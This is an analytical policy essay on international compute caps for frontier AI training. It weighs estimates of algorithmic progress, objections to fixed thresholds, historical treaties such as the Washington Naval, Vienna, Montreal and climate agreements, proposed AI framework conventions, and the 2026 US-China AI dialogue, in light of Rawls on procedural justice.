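Estimates of g vary widely. The threefold estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024), which MIRI used to choose its thresholds, covers pre-training between 2012 and 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. According to Epoch AI's summary, its main method gives a 6-fold fall each year in the compute needed for a given capability. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks only at models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models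 that had reached that level with the least compute so far. The median of these lines gives a 16-fold fall each year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement gives 60-fold.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range of uncertainty | Time until a run at the cap matches one ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | 2.1 years |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6-fold | 2 to 50 | 1.3 years |
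| Epoch AI article, author's best guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | 1 year |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 2 to 200 for the author's overall forecast of 20-fold | 0.8 years |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | As above | 0.6 years |

The ranges matter more than the central figures. Under the 2024 estimate alone, a tenfold gain could take anywhere from under seven months to more than five and a half years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), drawing on a 2024 study, gives a cautious range of 2-fold to 6-fold a year, at which a tenfold gain would take 1.3 to 3.3 years. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold.

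The Epoch AI article explains why the estimates are so poor. Researchers often don't know how much compute a company used, especially in post-training, and individual tests of capability become too easy within a few years. With so little data, comparing a single pair of models can produce an absurd result. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. If that pace continued for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of more than 200 million. More elaborate statistical models have problems too. One assumes that all companies have equally good methods at any given time, and a critic argued that correcting this could make the estimated rate of progress as much as nine times slower. The author still believes that the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year, because different approaches agree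 on that much.

A cap might also slow the algorithmic progress that makes it obsolete. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to the switch from LSTMs, an older design, to transformers and to a better balance between model size and data. The benefit of these changes grows with the size of the run. In the paper's experiments, the transformer needed about 6 times less compute than the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Since developers were increasing their compute about fourfold each year, they would have become more efficient every year even without new ideas. A cap would stop runs from growing, so these gains would stop growing too. However, the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, so applying the results to real models requires a long extrapolation.

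New ideas may need large amounts of compute too. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review in which a University of Chicago team found that the largest algorithmic advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate. But an amount that is large by historical standards can still be within a cap. Google DeepMind demonstrated the better balance between model size and data with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training it took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, which even the MIRI cap would have allowed.

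The highest estimates may also overstate how quickly a capped developer could produce something new. They measure catch-up progress, the fall in compute needed to reach a level that some model has already reached. Developers can achieve part of this through distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early language model made this way, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's performance with about 3 per cent of the training compute. But distillation alone does not take a small model beyond the best model available to copy. A cap meant to prevent superintelligence may therefore last longer than the catch-up rate suggests, although the full rate applies to a cap meant to stop existing dangerous capabilities from spreading.

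Reporting triggers can also become too low over time, as more and more models cross them. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 81 will exceed 10^26. Regulators may then want to raise a trigger to keep their workload manageable, even though better algorithms are a reason to lower it. A cap does not have this problem, because developers may not train any new models above it.

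Negotiators can allow for ageing by setting a cap below the level they consider dangerous. Suppose they believe danger begins at 10^26 FLOP with today's methods, and they want a cap that will last three years without revision. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, they must divide by 27, which gives a cap of about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The cap would have to be 10^23 if the yearly fall were 10-fold, and about 4.6 × 10^20 if it were 60-fold, which a single H100 could reach in two weeks. A safety margin is practical if progress is slow, but with fast progress the parties would have to ban a large amount of ordinary research to keep the number fixed.

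So ageing is mainly an objection to a number that the parties can't change. But lowering the cap only works while inspectors can find the smaller runs. At a 16-fold yearly fall, unmonitored runs would close the gap between the two main thresholds in the MIRI draft in about 20 months, compared with about four years at a threefold fall. *The Closing Window* points out that if progress continued until one consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model, governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible.

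### Unfairness

States would enter negotiations with very different technology. If they all agree to stop at a certain point, the states that are ahead keep their lead, and they also have the most influence over where that point is.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a clear example. It limited the total displacement of each power's capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. The United States and Britain were allowed 525,000 tons each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3, while France and Italy were allowed 175,000 each. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, based the ratio on the fleets the powers already had, including ships under construction. Japan wanted 70 per cent of the American total rather than 60. American codebreakers were reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams and knew that Japan would accept 60 if pressed.

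In return, the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific, which made it harder for them to attack Japan. The Japanese navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, also thought that his country would do worse without a treaty than with 60 per cent, because the United States could afford to build far more ships and Japan would probably lose an arms race.

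Many Japanese naval officers never accepted the ratio, and their influence grew. Meanwhile the powers competed to build cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number, until a 1930 treaty restricted those as well. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. It demanded equality with the United States and Britain, failed to get it, and walked out of the next naval conference in January 1936. The limits expired at the end of that year. In 1937 Japan began building the Yamato, a battleship almost twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed.

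The ratio was only one reason for the collapse. Japan had invaded Manchuria in 1931, and its government was turning against international agreements generally. But the unequal numbers gave opponents of the treaty a grievance the public could easily understand. The case suggests that a weaker state may accept unfair limits if it expects to fall further behind without them, and that it will want to renegotiate or leave once it no longer expects that.

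The proposed compute caps have no such ratio, since every country gets the same number, but countries start from unequal positions. The MIRI draft would let people keep using existing models that exceed its cap, which favours the countries whose companies built them. Finke estimates that the United States is about seven months ahead of China, and most other countries are much further behind. A country without a frontier model could use those whose weights are public, but it could not train an equivalent under the cap.

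A higher cap is not necessarily fairer. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated the compute cost of a run of 10^26 FLOP at about $70 million, on optimistic assumptions about prices. At the same price per FLOP, a run at Aguirre's cap would cost about $700 million, a thousand times as much as one at the MIRI cap. Very few organisations could afford that, so in practice his cap would let the leading companies continue and give little to anyone else. Gupta and Reddie make the related complaint that rules based on computing infrastructure give the companies that own it too much influence over policy.

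Katō gives the main reply to this charge. Without an agreement the leaders may extend their lead, so a state that is behind should compare a cap with the race it would otherwise face, rather than with perfect equality. Negotiators can also compensate that state, for example with access to existing models. These replies make it possible for a state to sign an unequal agreement willingly, though neither makes the agreement fair.

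### Lack of authority

A global cap should come from someone with the authority to impose it. The caps discussed so far come from a physicist, a few campaigners and the staff of a small non-profit, none of whom has been given that authority.

This is not a good objection to the drafts, because MIRI leaves the final choice to negotiators. If states ratify a treaty with a 10^24 threshold, the number has the authority of those states, wherever it came from. Most treaty provisions get their authority this way, since they usually start as a suggestion by some official or expert.

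A threshold that its negotiators accept can still seem arbitrary to states that had no part in the negotiations. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. India, which first tested one in 1974, has always rejected that distinction and never joined. A compute cap could cause a similar dispute, particularly if the United States and China chose the number and then denied AI chips to countries that refused it, as they could under the MIRI draft.

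Having the right to choose a number is also different from having a good reason for it. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU had the right to adopt 10^25 FLOP, but Hooker found no justification for that figure in the law. MIRI's researchers published detailed reasons for 10^24 FLOP but have no power to impose it.

A threshold without a clear purpose may not last, even if the right people chose it. Gupta and Reddie cite a January 2025 US rule that restricted exports of AI chips and model weights, partly based on training compute. Within four months, a new administration announced that it would withdraw the rule, saying the rule burdened industry and damaged diplomatic relations. In December 2025 the government allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to approved customers in China in exchange for a share of the revenue. Gupta and Reddie think this was easy because officials had never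 defined the harm the controls were supposed to prevent, so nobody had to show that the danger had passed. Other political changes may explain the reversal just as well. But parties to a treaty could make a cap harder to abandon by recording the harm it is meant to prevent.

### Which charges apply to any number

Some of the five charges apply to every numerical threshold, while others depend on which number the parties choose and whether they can change it.

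| Charge | What it applies to | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Line-drawing | Any number | There are nearly identical runs on either side of every line |
| Poor proxy | Any number of FLOP, and caps more than triggers | No amount of compute separates dangerous models from harmless ones |
| Ageing | A frozen number | The parties can lower the number for as long as inspectors can find the smaller runs |
| Unfairness | A badly chosen number, or one without compensation | The level of the cap affects who gives up most, and the parties can offer other benefits in return |
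| Lack of authority | Any number that the affected states have not accepted | Consent gives a number authority regardless of its size |

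## Agreements that settle procedure before numbers

Whether a numerical threshold becomes outdated, is unfair or lacks authority depends partly on how the parties choose it and whether they can change it. A process-first agreement settles those questions and leaves the number for later. Governments have tried this before, most famously to protect the ozone layer and the climate, with very different results.

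### The parts of a process-first design

Suppose two states agree to create a joint body that will set a training limit within two years. They need to settle six things to make that promise effective.

An agreement that settles procedure first must give a body, such as a small council or a conference of all the parties, the power to adopt a binding limit. It must also set the body's voting rule. Unanimity lets any party block a limit, while majority voting may require a state to obey a number it voted against, and states that expect this may refuse to join.

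The agreement should specify what evidence the body must consider, such as tests of the latest models or a scientific panel's estimate of algorithmic progress. Otherwise the body's members can pick a number without explaining it. The agreement should also require the parties to declare their large computing clusters and training runs from the start, so that the body knows how big recent runs were when it chooses a limit.

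The remaining parts are a deadline and a default rule, which applies if the deadline passes without a decision. The default strongly affects the bargaining. Suppose one state wants a cap of 10^25 FLOP, the other would rather have no cap, and any decision needs both votes. If training stays unlimited by default, the reluctant state can get its way by rejecting every proposal. If a cap of 10^24 takes effect at the deadline, that state has a reason to settle for 10^25. But the negotiators would then have to agree on 10^24 in advance, which is the kind of choice they wanted to postpone. They could avoid naming a figure by using the largest run reported before signature as the default limit, or by letting an arbitrator set it.

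A statement of principles has none of these parts. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which recognised the risks of advanced AI and the need to work together on them. But the declaration created no body with power over training and set no date for a decision, so a government could not break it by failing to agree on a limit.

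Process-first agreements often take the form of a framework convention, though many framework conventions lack some of the six parts. Villalobos and Maas's *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, a study of how a framework convention could work for AI, describes three kinds of clause that such a convention normally contains: objectives, broad commitments such as a duty to take "measures" or develop policies, and clauses that create a conference of the parties and a secretariat. Even vague commitments bind the parties as soon as the convention enters into force. None of these clauses sets a deadline or a default rule, so a state can comply with a typical framework convention indefinitely without accepting a specific limit.

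### From Vienna to Montreal

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used widely in refrigerators, foams and aerosol cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that protects living things from ultraviolet radiation. Governments began negotiating a treaty in 1982 but disagreed about controls. The United States, Canada and several Nordic countries wanted to restrict CFCs in aerosols, as some of them had already done at home. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, which would have restricted its own producers little because they had capacity to spare.

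The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, adopted on 22 March 1985, set no limits on any substance. The parties promised to take "appropriate measures" to protect the ozone layer, to cooperate on research and to send information to a conference of the parties, which could adopt protocols. CFCs appear only in an annex on research, in a list of chemicals that might affect the ozone layer.

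The negotiators passed a separate resolution that asked the UN Environment Programme to prepare a protocol on CFCs for adoption in 1987 if possible, and urged states to control their emissions until then. The talks now had a target date, but no default rule would apply if they failed.

Two months after the Vienna meeting, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling steeply each spring. Researchers had not yet proved that CFCs were the cause when governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. The protocol required industrialised countries to hold their consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels from July 1989, then cut it by 20 per cent from July 1993 and by 50 per cent from July 1998. It also froze consumption of three halons, chemicals used in fire extinguishers, from 1992. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person each year could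 delay these steps by ten years.

The 50 per cent figure was a political compromise. The United States had wanted an eventual cut of about 95 per cent, while the European Community had first proposed little more than a freeze. In 1990 the parties agreed to eliminate the five CFCs by 2000 and created a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change. In 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996 for industrialised countries. They could tighten existing limits through an adjustment procedure that did not require each state to ratify the change.

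Every member of the United Nations has since joined the protocol. In 2022 its scientific panel expected the ozone layer to recover to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica, if countries keep complying.

The Vienna Convention was only partly responsible for the Montreal limits. It entered into force on 22 September 1988, a year after governments had agreed to those limits, and its conference of the parties first met in 1989, so its formal institutions had no part in choosing the first numbers. Governments reached them through talks that the UN Environment Programme kept going, with a target date and a shared research effort.

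### From Rio to Kyoto and Paris

Governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change on 9 May 1992 and opened it for signature at the Rio summit in June. It entered into force on 21 March 1994. Its objective is to stabilise greenhouse gases in the atmosphere at a level that prevents dangerous interference with the climate, but it gives no figure for that level. Industrialised countries accepted the aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, but the wording was too loose to bind them.

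The convention required national reports and created a scientific advisory body. It also required the conference of the parties to review, at its first session, whether the industrialised countries' commitments were adequate. The conference met in Berlin in 1995, decided they were not, and gave itself until 1997 to agree on stronger ones. But the parties have never agreed on a general voting rule, so they take most decisions by consensus.

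The Kyoto Protocol of 11 December 1997 added binding numbers. Industrialised countries had to cut their combined emissions to an average of at least 5 per cent below 1990 levels over 2008 to 2012. Their individual targets ranged from a cut of 8 per cent for the European Union and 7 per cent for the United States to an increase of 8 per cent for Australia and 10 per cent for Iceland. Developing countries, including China and India, had no targets.

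A few months earlier, the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against joining any agreement that limited industrialised countries' emissions without new commitments from developing countries. The Clinton administration signed the protocol but never submitted it to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001. It entered into force in 2005, eleven years after the convention did. Canada gave notice in 2011 that it would withdraw. The remaining parties agreed on new targets for 2013 to 2020, which did not take legal effect until the last day of that period, 31 December 2020.

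Under the Paris Agreement of 12 December 2015, each party chooses its own climate target and must submit a new one every five years, which should be more ambitious than the last. Parties are also legally required to report on their progress, but not to meet their targets. They share the goal of holding warming well below 2 °C and trying to limit it to 1.5 °C. The agreement entered into force in under a year. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

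Opinions on this record differ. The countries that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol met their targets for the first period, although some bought credits from abroad and much of the overall fall in emissions came from the collapse of Soviet-era industry. Nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement. But annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are around 60 per cent higher than in 1990, and the UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* projected about 2.8 °C of warming this century under current policies. Villalobos and Maas cite research suggesting that the 1992 convention may be partly to blame for delayed emissions cuts because it lacked concrete duties.

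### Why the results differed

On paper, the climate convention was a more complete process-first design than the Vienna Convention. Unlike the Vienna Convention, it required a review of the parties' commitments at a set time. It also had a permanent scientific advisory body. Neither convention had a default rule. A missing design element is therefore a poor explanation for why the climate treaties have achieved less.

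Ozone depletion and climate change were very different problems. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs and could develop and sell substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, endorsed international limits in 1986. Carbon dioxide comes from power stations, vehicles, factories and heating in every country, and a country that cuts its emissions bears the cost while the whole world shares the benefit. The Montreal Protocol also made joining more attractive by restricting trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, while Kyoto had no comparable penalty.

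A limit on frontier training would resemble both cases. As with CFCs, governments could concentrate on a few suppliers, in this case the companies that make advanced chips. But AI companies have no obvious substitute for a frontier model, and governments value leadership in AI for military and economic reasons. No country thought it would gain a military advantage by making more CFCs than its rivals. So the ozone treaties show that a process-first agreement can lead quickly to strict limits, but they are weak evidence that it would do so for AI.

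### A framework convention for AI

Villalobos and Maas think a framework convention may be the most workable form for a global AI treaty, if it is stronger than most earlier ones. They compare it with a "piecemeal" approach, in which states negotiate a separate, detailed treaty on each issue.

Their main argument is political. If current trends continued, the United States and its allies might agree among themselves on safety rules loose enough to preserve their lead. Countries that felt excluded might then form a rival group, perhaps led by China, that put more emphasis on sharing the benefits of AI. Both groups could accept a convention with broad common duties and work out the details later. Membership would also guarantee each state a place in those negotiations.

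Waiting to write detailed rules may also improve them. Governments know little about the effects of a new technology, and by the time they know more, the technology is hard to change (the Collingridge dilemma). A two-stage treaty lets governments create institutions early and write the detailed rules when they are better informed. A single detailed treaty, written too early, might leave them with bad rules for decades, because multilateral treaties are hard to amend.

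Villalobos and Maas also set out serious drawbacks. States may treat vague minimum duties as the most they have to do. AI could cause harm sooner than climate change, or harm that is harder to repair, while protocols often take many years. The two best-known protocols to the 1992 biodiversity convention, for instance, entered into force ten and twenty-one years after it did. Villalobos and Maas cite the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, who argues that governments resort to a framework convention because they are deadlocked, so negotiations on specific protocols will also be slow. Some states may ratify the framework convention and then refuse its protocols. At worst, the framework convention would create an illusion of comprehensive regulation and displace better treaties.

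To reduce these risks, they recommend a hybrid convention that would set detailed duties wherever states already agree and leave the rest to protocols. The 1989 Basel Convention on hazardous waste did something similar, with detailed rules on shipments and a later protocol on liability. For AI, the parties would immediately accept some prohibitions, and an international institution would start checking compliance at the same time. The convention would also list protocols that the parties must negotiate, perhaps by set dates, and could make access to markets or to the benefits of AI conditional on compliance.

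The dates would give the convention something close to a deadline. But it would require parties only to negotiate, not to reach a decision, and Villalobos and Maas propose no default rule if negotiations fail.

The proposed ban would cover highly advanced systems that can plan over long periods, might pursue goals their developers did not intend, or would be very easy to misuse. Inspectors can't test for these properties before a system is trained, so the ban would need a measurable substitute such as compute. The parties would therefore have to discuss numbers at the start for this part of the treaty.

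### Four tiers of risk

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* describes the institutions in more detail. The convention would have a broad objective, "beneficial, safe and inclusive" AI for all humanity, and few institutions beyond a conference of the parties, so that states could agree on it quickly. The paper suggests nine possible protocols. Three concern the benefits of AI, including access to it and a fair distribution of the income it generates. Four concern the risks of threats to public safety, concentrations of power, manipulation and military use. The last two concern how humanity should make decisions about future AI.

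The public-safety protocol would come early because the harm it addresses could be catastrophic and might be only a few years away. A core group of states could adopt it before the rest joined. The protocol would sort AI systems into four tiers.

| Assessed risk to global public safety | Rule |
|---|---|
| Negligible | No common international restrictions |
| Manageable | Developers and users need a licence that meets common standards |
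| Tolerable | Only a joint international laboratory may develop and run the system |
| Unacceptable | Nobody may develop the system until adequate safety methods exist |

A political council would decide how much risk falls into each tier, and a scientific commission would estimate how risky particular kinds of system are. The paper mentions nuclear power regulation as a model. Nuclear regulators typically require the chance of severe core damage to be below 1 in 10,000 per year. If the council adopted a similar standard for AI catastrophes, the commission would have to work out which systems met it, using capability tests and rough indicators such as training compute.

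This arrangement separates the political choice from the scientific one. Voters and governments can debate a tolerable chance of disaster more easily than they can debate 10^25 FLOP. Converting that chance into a compute cap is difficult because methods for estimating such risks are still at an early stage. Where scientists disagree, the paper recommends that regulators act on the most cautious estimate within a reasonable range. If credible estimates of the point at which training becomes unacceptably risky ran from 10^25 to 10^28 FLOP, the cap would be 10^25. Developers would then have a reason to help improve the estimates, but until they succeeded, the cap would mostly reflect the scientists' uncertainty.

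The paper gives the council wide powers, including amending the protocol, setting priorities for the joint laboratory and deciding on enforcement. It does not specify how the council would vote. A council in which the United States and China each had a veto would probably set different tiers from one that decided by majority. The paper's only timetable is that states should adopt the convention and first protocols as soon as possible.

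### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights is the only binding framework convention on AI that governments have adopted. It requires parties to ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to assess and reduce the risks to these, but it sets no compute threshold.

The convention has some of the procedure that a limit would need. Each party must report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and periodically afterwards, and the conference can consider additions to the convention. But the convention does not instruct the conference to set a limit on training, whether by a given date or in response to given evidence. It would also be an awkward place to add one. Villalobos and Maas point to its exceptions for private actors, national security, national defence and activities before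 deployment, and most frontier training is done by private companies before deployment. States outside the original group can join only if the existing parties agree unanimously, and many may not want to join a treaty they had little part in negotiating.

### Appeals from the industry in 2026

The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* has no legal force. In September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, proposed three steps in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, companies would coordinate on the pace of progress, and governments would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026).

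Evaluators inside companies could supply some of the evidence that a process-first agreement needs. But companies can withdraw voluntary promises, and they can't create a body with authority over states. Some also doubt that a general slowdown is necessary. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg implied this in September, while noting that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

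### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China have most of the leading developers, so an agreement between them could cover most frontier training. China's commerce ministry said on 24 September 2026 that the two countries had held a first dialogue on AI during their eighth round of trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had arranged the dialogue with the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng so that the two countries could notify each other of threats, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

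Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. Trump had said beforehand that AI would be a big topic, but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is" and that China took the same position (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), but the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House replaced "AI" with "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers.

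In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

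The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed no major military operation should start without a human being involved, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported. Neither side included this in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted. The understanding covers military use of AI and would not restrict training.

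The governments had planned another session of the AI dialogue for November, but it is unclear whether officials held it. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

The table compares these arrangements with the two environmental conventions and the two proposals. None of them has a default rule that applies if the parties fail to agree on a limit.

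| Agreement or proposal | Body that could adopt a limit | Voting rule | Evidence | Deadline | Reporting in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention, 1985 | Conference of the parties | For amendments only | Shared research | Target of 1987 in a separate resolution | Yes |
| Climate convention, 1992 | Conference of the parties | For amendments only | Scientific advisory body | Review of commitments at the first session | Yes |
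| Villalobos and Maas | Conference of the parties | Open | Open | Possible dates for negotiating protocols | At least basic verification |
| *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* | Council, under the safety protocol | Open | Scientific commission | None | Monitoring under the safety protocol |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | None with that task | None for a limit | None for a limit | None | Reports on human-rights duties |
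| US-China dialogue, 2026 | None | None | None | None | Incident alerts, with details unsettled |

The dialogue is closer to a statement of principles than to a process-first agreement. The incident channel could become a duty to report, but it concerns incidents that have already happened, so the parties could use it fully without learning anything about the size of each other's training runs.

### Governments that reject a limit

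The US government opposes international limits in principle. Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. After the September summit he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that he claimed the US was at least a year ahead of China and accused China of wanting to stop American progress. Bessent has argued that keeping this lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. However, after Shenzhen Trump also said that he and Xi both want regulations, according to a Fox News report cited by Mint, though he may have meant domestic rules.

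China's government is more favourable to international rules, though it has not publicly asked for a cap on training in these talks. When a journalist asked whether the dialogue with Washington was enough, a foreign ministry spokesman said the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In 2025 Xi promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, possibly based in Shanghai, which could set rules and treat AI as a public good, as Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reported. Such an organisation could become the deciding body in a process-first agreement, but the United States has rejected efforts to regulate AI through international bodies.

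Other politicians want to move faster. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said in Shenzhen that it was "past time" for international frameworks, according to Daily Sabah. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US Congress, has called for pausing advanced AI development and banning superintelligence, VOA reported.

A process-first agreement requires less of a reluctant government than a cap does, because the government can sign without accepting any number. It still has to accept that the process might lead to a limit. A government that believes it is ahead in AI and intends to stay ahead has little reason to accept that possibility, unless it has a veto and training stays unlimited by default.

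## Whether deferring the number removes the arbitrariness

Supporters of a process-first agreement can claim that it avoids the charge of arbitrariness altogether, because it contains no limit to criticise. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A limit is arbitrary only if the parties it binds have no reason to accept it over rival limits.
2. A procedure that the parties have agreed on gives them such a reason.
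3. A process-first agreement imposes no number until the procedure has produced one.
4. Therefore a process-first agreement never imposes an arbitrary limit.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. But "a reason to accept" a limit can mean a reason to comply with it or a reason to believe it will work. A government that ratified a treaty has a reason to comply with its cap of 10^24 FLOP, but it may have no reason to think that the cap is low enough to prevent a disaster or high enough to avoid waste. If an agreed procedure supplies only a reason to comply, the argument answers the charges of unfairness and lack of authority, but not the charges that compute is a poor proxy and that caps become outdated.

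### What a fair procedure can justify

In *A Theory of Justice* (1999), the philosopher John Rawls distinguished three ways a procedure can relate to a just outcome. In perfect procedural justice, people know independently what a fair result is and have a procedure that is sure to produce it. For example, if the person who cuts a cake takes the last piece, he has every incentive to cut equal slices. A criminal trial is an example of imperfect procedural justice. The right result is to convict the defendant only if he committed the offence, but even a careful court sometimes gets this wrong. Pure procedural justice has no independent standard for the result. If people freely make a series of fair bets and nobody cheats, the final distribution of money is fair, whatever it is.

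*Procedural justice* (2015), an entry in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*, explains that people judge a system of trials by the verdicts it produces, but judge the result of a lottery by whether the organisers ran it fairly.

An agreed procedure is not enough to justify a cap meant to prevent harm, because the cap can still fail to prevent it. Suppose a joint body follows every rule and adopts a cap of 10^27 FLOP, and a model trained with 10^26 then causes a catastrophe. The parties would conclude that they had set the cap too high, however fair the vote. Someone who loses a fair lottery has no such complaint. A cap is more like a verdict, which can be wrong even when the trial is properly conducted. Rawls classed institutions that aim at an already specified goal as cases of imperfect procedural justice.

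A good estimate may matter more than fairness in setting a cap on training. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* gives the example of an official deciding how much food to stockpile for an emergency. Everyone wants the stockpile to be sufficient, so the official needs a good estimate more than a fair way of settling rival claims. The same is true of a training cap to the extent that all states want to avoid a catastrophe.

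The comparison with a trial has limits, because the right cap also depends on how much risk the parties will tolerate and who should give up most. Two governments could agree on every scientific question and still want different caps. A fair procedure can do more to justify these choices than to settle the scientific questions. Rawls also allowed that a procedure might make an outcome just only if the outcome falls within a certain range. If the evidence showed that caps below 10^25 were needlessly strict and caps above 10^26 were reckless, a fair vote would be a good way to choose a cap between those two limits. At present the proposed caps differ by a factor of a thousand, and only better evidence can narrow that range.

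A coin toss between caps of 10^24 and 10^27 would be quick and treat both sides equally, but governments would reject it because they expect a longer procedure to have a better chance of reaching a good answer. That better chance comes from the evidence the body considers, so a body with equal votes and no access to data would be fair but would give the parties little reason to trust its number. The rules must also settle who gets the benefit of the doubt. Criminal courts require strong proof because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. Requiring proof of danger before the body can adopt a cap would favour more training when the evidence is uncertain, whereas requiring developers to prove first that a run is safe would favour the cap.

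Rawls added that a fair procedure makes its outcome fair only if people actually carry out the procedure. MIRI therefore can't defend its 10^24 FLOP threshold by arguing that fair negotiators might have chosen it. For the same reason, a process-first agreement doesn't justify the training that companies do before the joint body decides.

### The numbers inside a procedure

A process-first agreement leaves out the cap, but it must set other numbers from the start. The parties have to agree on how many seats the deciding body has and what majority it needs to adopt a limit. On a council of five, three opponents can block a limit under simple majority rule, but two can block it if four votes are required. The duty to report large training runs also needs a threshold, in FLOP or chips.

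Finke proposes a five-year agreement with an optional two-year extension and a right to withdraw on four months' notice. He bases the notice period on a scenario in which a state outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice immediately would be free to train again by the time the outsider was ready. By comparison, the Biological Weapons Convention requires three months' notice, the 1991 START treaty on American and Soviet nuclear forces required six, and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons requires twelve.

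Finke's four-month figure has a better justification than many proposed caps, but it can also go out of date. He notes that construction times might fall, particularly if the agreement restricts smaller data centres that are easier to build.

Even the incident channel that the United States and China announced in September needs a threshold. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo explains that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. They might define the threshold with a description rather than a number, such as an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in the other country, but they would still have to choose where to set it.

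Many procedural numbers are harmless. A two-year deadline is no better than a 25-month one, but nobody loses much from the choice. States may also find a voting rule easier to accept than a cap if they can't predict which side it will favour. With only two states, whose preferences are well known, that uncertainty mostly disappears. Each can work out how a veto or a casting vote would affect the final cap, and will bargain over the rule accordingly.

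Supporters of deferral could reply that these numbers, such as those in a voting rule, are legitimate because all the parties accepted them when they signed. That is a good reply, but consent would equally justify a cap of 10^24 FLOP in the original treaty.

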